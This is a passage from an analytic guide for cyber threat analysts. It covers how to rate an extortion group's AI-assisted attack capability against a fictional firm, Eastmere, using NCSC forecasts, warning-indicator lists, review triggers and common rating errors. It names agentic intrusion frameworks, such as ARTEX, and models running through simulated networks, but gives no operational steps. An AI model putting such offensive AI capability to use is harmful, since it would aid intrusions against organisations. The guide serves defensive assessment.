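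That result doesn't prove the NCSC wrong. The models started inside a simulated network with no active defenders, and events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. The forecast is also hard to check, because "advanced" isn't defined and "to 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. But an analyst who still used the forecast in December 2026 to argue that a skilled person must be directing an advanced intrusion would have been relying on an outdated view of AI.

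It was nevertheless one of the more useful judgments in the document, because it could turn out to be wrong. Five of the six key judgments contain the phrase "almost certainly", and some are very safe, such as the judgment that AI would continue to make parts of intrusions more effective and efficient. The NCSC also sensibly warned readers that technical surprise was likely.

Some forecasts seem to be coming true early. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an NCSC judgment that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. By 24 November 2026, organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks in which AI agents exploited familiar weaknesses.

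On 1 December, four weeks after launching its annual report, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which said that progress in leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after the Zero Energy result and expose less of their systems to the internet. The forecasts to 2028 may still hold, but an organisation that planned to review its own assessment only after the next one came out could have waited more than a year.

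### Warning indicators

Intelligence agencies have long used indicator lists to notice when a judgment needs revision. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, writes that American agencies began compiling lists in about 1948 of things the Soviet Union would probably do before starting a war. Analysts drew on what any country must do before it attacks, what they knew of Soviet military doctrine, and Soviet behavior in recent crises.

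A useful indicator is specific. Instead of "mobilisation of manpower", a list might have a dozen entries for separate steps in calling up troops. For the extortionists, "shows interest in Eastmere" is too vague. Better entries would be a payment for an Eastmere login, an approach to one of its employees, or questions about the company that stores its backups.

Grabo calls the indicator list "a tool but not a panacea". Even before a major war, a country takes only a small fraction of the listed steps, and intelligence agencies detect fewer still. The agencies also stopped sorting indicators into early and late, because the timing varied too much. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since May, while preparations to crush the 1956 Hungarian revolt took only a few days. Grabo thinks the list's greatest benefit may be that analysts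 have to work out the adversary's likely steps to write it.

She considers a chronology more useful than any list. The analyst enters every relevant event, rumour and report under the date the event happened, even if the news arrived much later. Suppose the extortionists' scripts date from August but leaked in December. An analyst who filed them under December might think the group had just started using a model, and would overlook whatever it had done with one in the autumn.

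Grabo also tells analysts to judge capability before intent. Some analysts who thought an attack unlikely played down evidence of a military buildup or failed to report it. An analyst who believes a criminal group only wants quick money could make the same mistake by leaving out a new model that would let the group do something worse.

The analyst's lists track what the adversary does, and with AI that isn't enough. The extortionists could become more capable overnight, without buying, building or saying anything, because a company in another country released a model. So she also needs a list of changes in the technology the group could use.

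### When to review a rating

When a leading hosted model is released, the analyst should check whether the group can get it and how far its safeguards would get in the way. Often the rating will stay almost unchanged for now. But if open-weight models continue to lag behind hosted ones by four to seven months, the next major review will be due roughly that long after the release.

An open-weight release can change the rating immediately, because the group can download the model. Developers publish new models too often to do a full review for each one. A sensible rule for Eastmere would be to recalculate the rating when an independent test shows that a new open model gets further through a simulated network than GLM-5.2 does.

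Packaged attack frameworks change what people can do with models they already have. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, identified ARTEX as the main framework at the time and named five others: Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. Martin reports that the agency said these frameworks gave the typical attacker no new capability, but also said they contributed to "an uplift in capability".

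Those statements can both be true. A framework may use only familiar methods but search more thoroughly, learn from failures faster and cost less to run, so an attacker can make many more attempts. In the Eastmere calculation, the extra attempts would raise the chance of success from 5% for one attempt towards 18% for five. Heavy traffic makes such frameworks easier to detect, but that helps Eastmere very little while nobody is watching at night, and the NCSC warns that future versions may be quieter.

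It also says that "different tools come and go". An analyst who watched only for ARTEX would miss its successor, so an indicator should describe a kind of software, such as a free framework that runs a whole intrusion from one instruction.

A review can leave the rating unchanged. ODNI asks analysts to explain why a judgment has changed or stayed the same, without stock phrases. A useful entry would be "No change, because the new model is not open and the group has shown no sign of access to it." Reviews should also happen at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, because some changes are not announced. For example, a provider may loosen its safeguards, or a criminal reseller may start offering a better model.

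### Common errors

An analyst who has learned that AI helps everyone may wrongly start rating every group as elite. Signs of this mistake are ratings that hardly vary and that rest mainly on "uses AI" or a long list of techniques. Such ratings don't help a hospital choose between defences. The analyst should ask what each group tried and failed to do, and what it can do that most others can't. If the analyst can't name any such ability, the group probably isn't elite.

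**Dismissing careless actors.** The opposite error is to rate an actor's capability low because it left a server open or made other clumsy mistakes. One sign of this error is an assessment that describes the mistakes at length but has no separate line for AI-assisted capability. The FortiGate attacker stored plans and stolen passwords unencrypted, yet got into more than 600 devices. Investigators are more likely to identify a careless attacker, but they may do so too late to help the victims. Carelessness also leaves more evidence, so it should often raise the analyst's confidence without lowering the capability rating.

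An analyst can count AI twice by crediting the extortionists with the skill to write their scripts and then adding the benefit of a model. In the four-step table, the group had a 25% chance of gaining administrator control without a model and 50% with one. An analyst who mistakes the 50% for the group's unaided ability and doubles it for AI gets 100%, which raises the estimate for the whole attack from about 5% to 10.5%. A reviewer can spot this error when the same evidence appears under both operator skill and AI-assisted capability.

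Statistics can also lead to counting AI twice, since success rates from 2026 incidents already include attackers who used AI. Anthropic's score may have the same problem. A custom tool can earn an account points for sophistication even if Claude wrote it, and Claude's ability to write it also earns points under vulnerability. The rank correlation of 0.96 suggests that this rarely changes the order much.

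The error of relying on old evaluations is easiest to spot when an assessment cites a test without naming the model or the date, and harder to spot when it repeats the conclusion of an older assessment that relied on a test from the year before. The analyst should trace each estimate back to the original test and write the test's date beside the number. If the test used a weaker model than the group can now download, the result is at best a lower bound on what the stronger model can contribute.

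Analysts can also overreact to new results. The extortionists have neither an Astra model without safeguards nor a foothold in Eastmere's network, so the Zero Energy result is no reason to raise their estimated 12% chance of success.
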